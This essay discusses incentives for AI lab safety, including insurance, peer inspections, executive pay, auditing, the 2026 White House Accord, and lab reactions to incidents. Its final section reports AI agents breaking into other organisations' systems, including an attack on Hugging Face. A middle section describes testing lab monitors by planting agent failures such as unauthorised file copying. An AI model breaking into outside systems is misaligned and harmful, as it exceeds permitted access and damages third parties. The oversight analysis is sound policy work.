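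Suppose a law requires a lab to carry $50 billion of insurance, and the insurer estimates a one in 500 chance of a full claim each year. Expected claims are $100 million a year, so the premium would be at least that much. If a $10 million security improvement convinces the insurer that the chance has halved, expected claims fall by $50 million a year. If the insurer passes on even a quarter of that saving, the lab has a commercial reason to make the improvement.

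Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurers try to prevent this by making the company pay part of each claim, inspecting its work and refusing cover if it ignores safety rules. Some have also paid for safety research. But Trout acknowledges cases where insurers set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged companies to comply only superficially and hide information.

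Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear by itself. He proposes a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The law would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a lab with a pure captive would mostly be moving money between its own accounts. In a mutual, each lab would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful.

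The proposal is a legal and economic argument that has not been tested in practice. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. The largest difficulty is pricing, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the one-in-500 figure. Two careful insurers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Insurers also cannot compensate people for permanently losing control of AI. At best, insurance would make labs more careful about accidents that society can survive, and some of the same precautions might help against worse ones.

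### How nuclear operators rate each other

American nuclear power companies have the kind of mutual that Trout recommends, and they also help inspect each other's plants. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their competitors' plants did.

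The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It considers the institute's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs the operator money as well as embarrassing it. The insurer gets an expert opinion that would be hard to form from accident statistics, because serious accidents are so rare.

It is hard to say how much the grades improved safety. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules in those years.

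Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years when, in 1987, the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. The institute then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. Much of the effect of the institute's criticism probably came from the regulator's threat.

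AI labs would find such visits more awkward because an engineer from a rival lab could learn valuable secrets, whereas power stations mostly sell the same product and use well-known technology. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of up to $20 million for starting inspections between labs, which might overcome some of the labs' reluctance. An insurer could keep the inspections going by offering lower premiums to labs that accept them, and independent inspectors could examine the most sensitive systems.

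### Tying executives' pay to safety

A board can also reward safety directly. After Chinese and Russian hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it would base part of its senior executives' pay on security. Part of each executive's bonus rewarded individual performance, and from July 2024 a third of that part depended on a board committee's assessment of their cybersecurity work.

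The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the preceding year because of the break-ins, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his share awards took his total pay to about $79 million, so the reduction cut his total pay by only around 6%. Nobody can tell from this case whether the new bonus improved security, because Microsoft made many other changes to its security work at the same time.

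The sums would have to be much larger at an AI lab. At Anthropic, a 10% fall in the share price would cut the value of each top executive's 2026 awards by $36 million, so a $1 million bonus for safety would hardly affect a launch decision. The board could instead make a large part of the share awards depend on safety, but it would then need a measure of safety that executives couldn't easily manipulate.

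Factories and building sites have long had this problem. Many pay workers or managers a bonus when a team reports no injuries. If 20 workers each lose a $500 bonus when one of them reports a cut, that report costs the team $10,000. The team can protect its bonus by working more carefully or by not reporting injuries, which is often easier.

Companies leave many injuries out of their records, but researchers know less about how much of this is because of bonuses. Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the official injury records of 38 contractors on a large American building site with medical claims. The contractors had recorded about 3 injuries per 100 workers and left out another 11. Those with a poor safety culture failed to record 81% of their injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one. The study did not test bonuses. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the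 research on safety incentives in 2012, it found only two studies that examined reporting, and neither found a link between incentives and reporting. But several experts told the agency that bonuses for low injury rates discouraged reporting.

Injury counts can also be accurate and still miss the main danger. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them its own employees. The company told shareholders that 2010 was its best year for safety by its own measures, and it paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. An AI lab that paid bonuses for reducing harmful chatbot answers could likewise do well on that measure just before a catastrophe.

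### What could a lab measure that its staff can't distort?

Probst and colleagues could detect missing injuries because doctors and insurers kept separate records. A lab's board should look for measures that it can also check against separate records. The lab's own count of incidents is a poor choice, since the people who earn the bonus also decide which incidents to record. The amount of compute used for safety is easier to check, but researchers can still label other projects as safety work.

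The board could hire outsiders to secretly plant failures. For example, they could make an AI agent try to copy files it shouldn't open, then check whether the lab's monitoring catches it. Staff can't hide these failures because the outsiders have a complete list. If the lab catches 40 of 50 planted failures, its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If it also recorded 20 real incidents that year, there were probably about 25 in total. Real failures may be subtler than planted ones, so the true number could be much higher.

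Staff could still game this measure by learning what the planted failures look like. The outsiders would have to keep changing the failures, and the lab shouldn't choose or dismiss them by itself. The outsiders should also check how often the monitoring raises false alarms, because a system that flags everything would catch all 50.

Incident reports are still valuable, but the lab should separate them from pay. It could reward people for reporting problems early, however many there are, and penalise executives only for incidents that outsiders discover first. Similarly, pilots in the US who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

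No measure of this kind covers the most important decisions, such as whether to launch a model whose dangers nobody understands well. For these decisions, the board could delay part of executives' share awards for five years or more and let an independent committee reduce them if serious problems come to light. That would give executives a reason to care about harm that appears after launch, at least up to the value of their shares.

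### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text asks each company for four things:

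- Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The board committee could give a cautious employee somewhere to take a concern besides the executives in charge of a launch. But no company has to do any of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor. The accord also contains no penalties, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits or spend a minimum amount of compute on safety.

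The accord also leaves each lab free to develop as fast as it likes, so Gan argues that it won't slow the race. In the model, the accord can reduce risk only by getting labs to do more or better safety research. The model doesn't include the monitoring itself, which might catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage.

The audits will be more useful if the labs don't choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired a firm to measure its pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that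 a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and a regulator could punish the factories. But AI labs could copy the central fund and the random assignment without waiting for a law.

The follow-up has been modest so far. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says governments could later turn its measures into law. Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". A definition would help if Congress later wrote rules for such systems, but it doesn't require the labs to do anything.

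An agreement on speed would be harder to keep. In Gan's model, any lab that promised to slow down would gain by breaking its promise, so the agreement has to bind every lab. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since rivals who agree on how fast to develop products can look like a cartel.

Gan finds that complete openness would remove the incentive to race, even without a limit on speed. If every lab published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real labs would publish late and keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals and criminals would also read the results, which could create new dangers.

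### What made labs move resources in 2026

The labs changed their plans fastest when their own AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security protocols, according to a Fortune headline of 18 August. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, said in an August post that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

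No grant, prize or pledge described so far has stopped a lab's main training work for even a day. Unlike a general warning about AI, the break-ins had identifiable victims with their own records, so the labs couldn't easily play them down. They also raised the prospect of lawsuits and investigations and suggested that the next training run might cause another attack, so continuing at full speed had become risky for the labs themselves.

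A pause doesn't necessarily lead to more safety research. While training is stopped, a lab can use the idle chips to test its safeguards, but it can also use them to serve customers or prepare the next capability experiment. To tell whether safety research increased, an outsider would need to know how many people and chips the lab assigned to it before the incident, during the pause and six months later. The new security measures may last longer than the pause, but they mainly protect against the kind of failure that has already happened.

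Relying on incidents is also dangerous. If every report of a break-in leads to an expensive pause, staff have a reason not to report one, just like workers who would lose a bonus by reporting an injury. And the first serious failure might do far more damage than the attack on Hugging Face.

A government or insurer could make better use of labs' reaction to incidents by agreeing with them in advance on how they will respond. For example, a lab could commit to moving 10% of its research compute to safety for three months after any agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, with an auditor to confirm the move. Reporting the incident within 48 hours would halve the commitment. Labs would probably be most willing to accept such terms in the weeks after an incident, while its consequences are still fresh.
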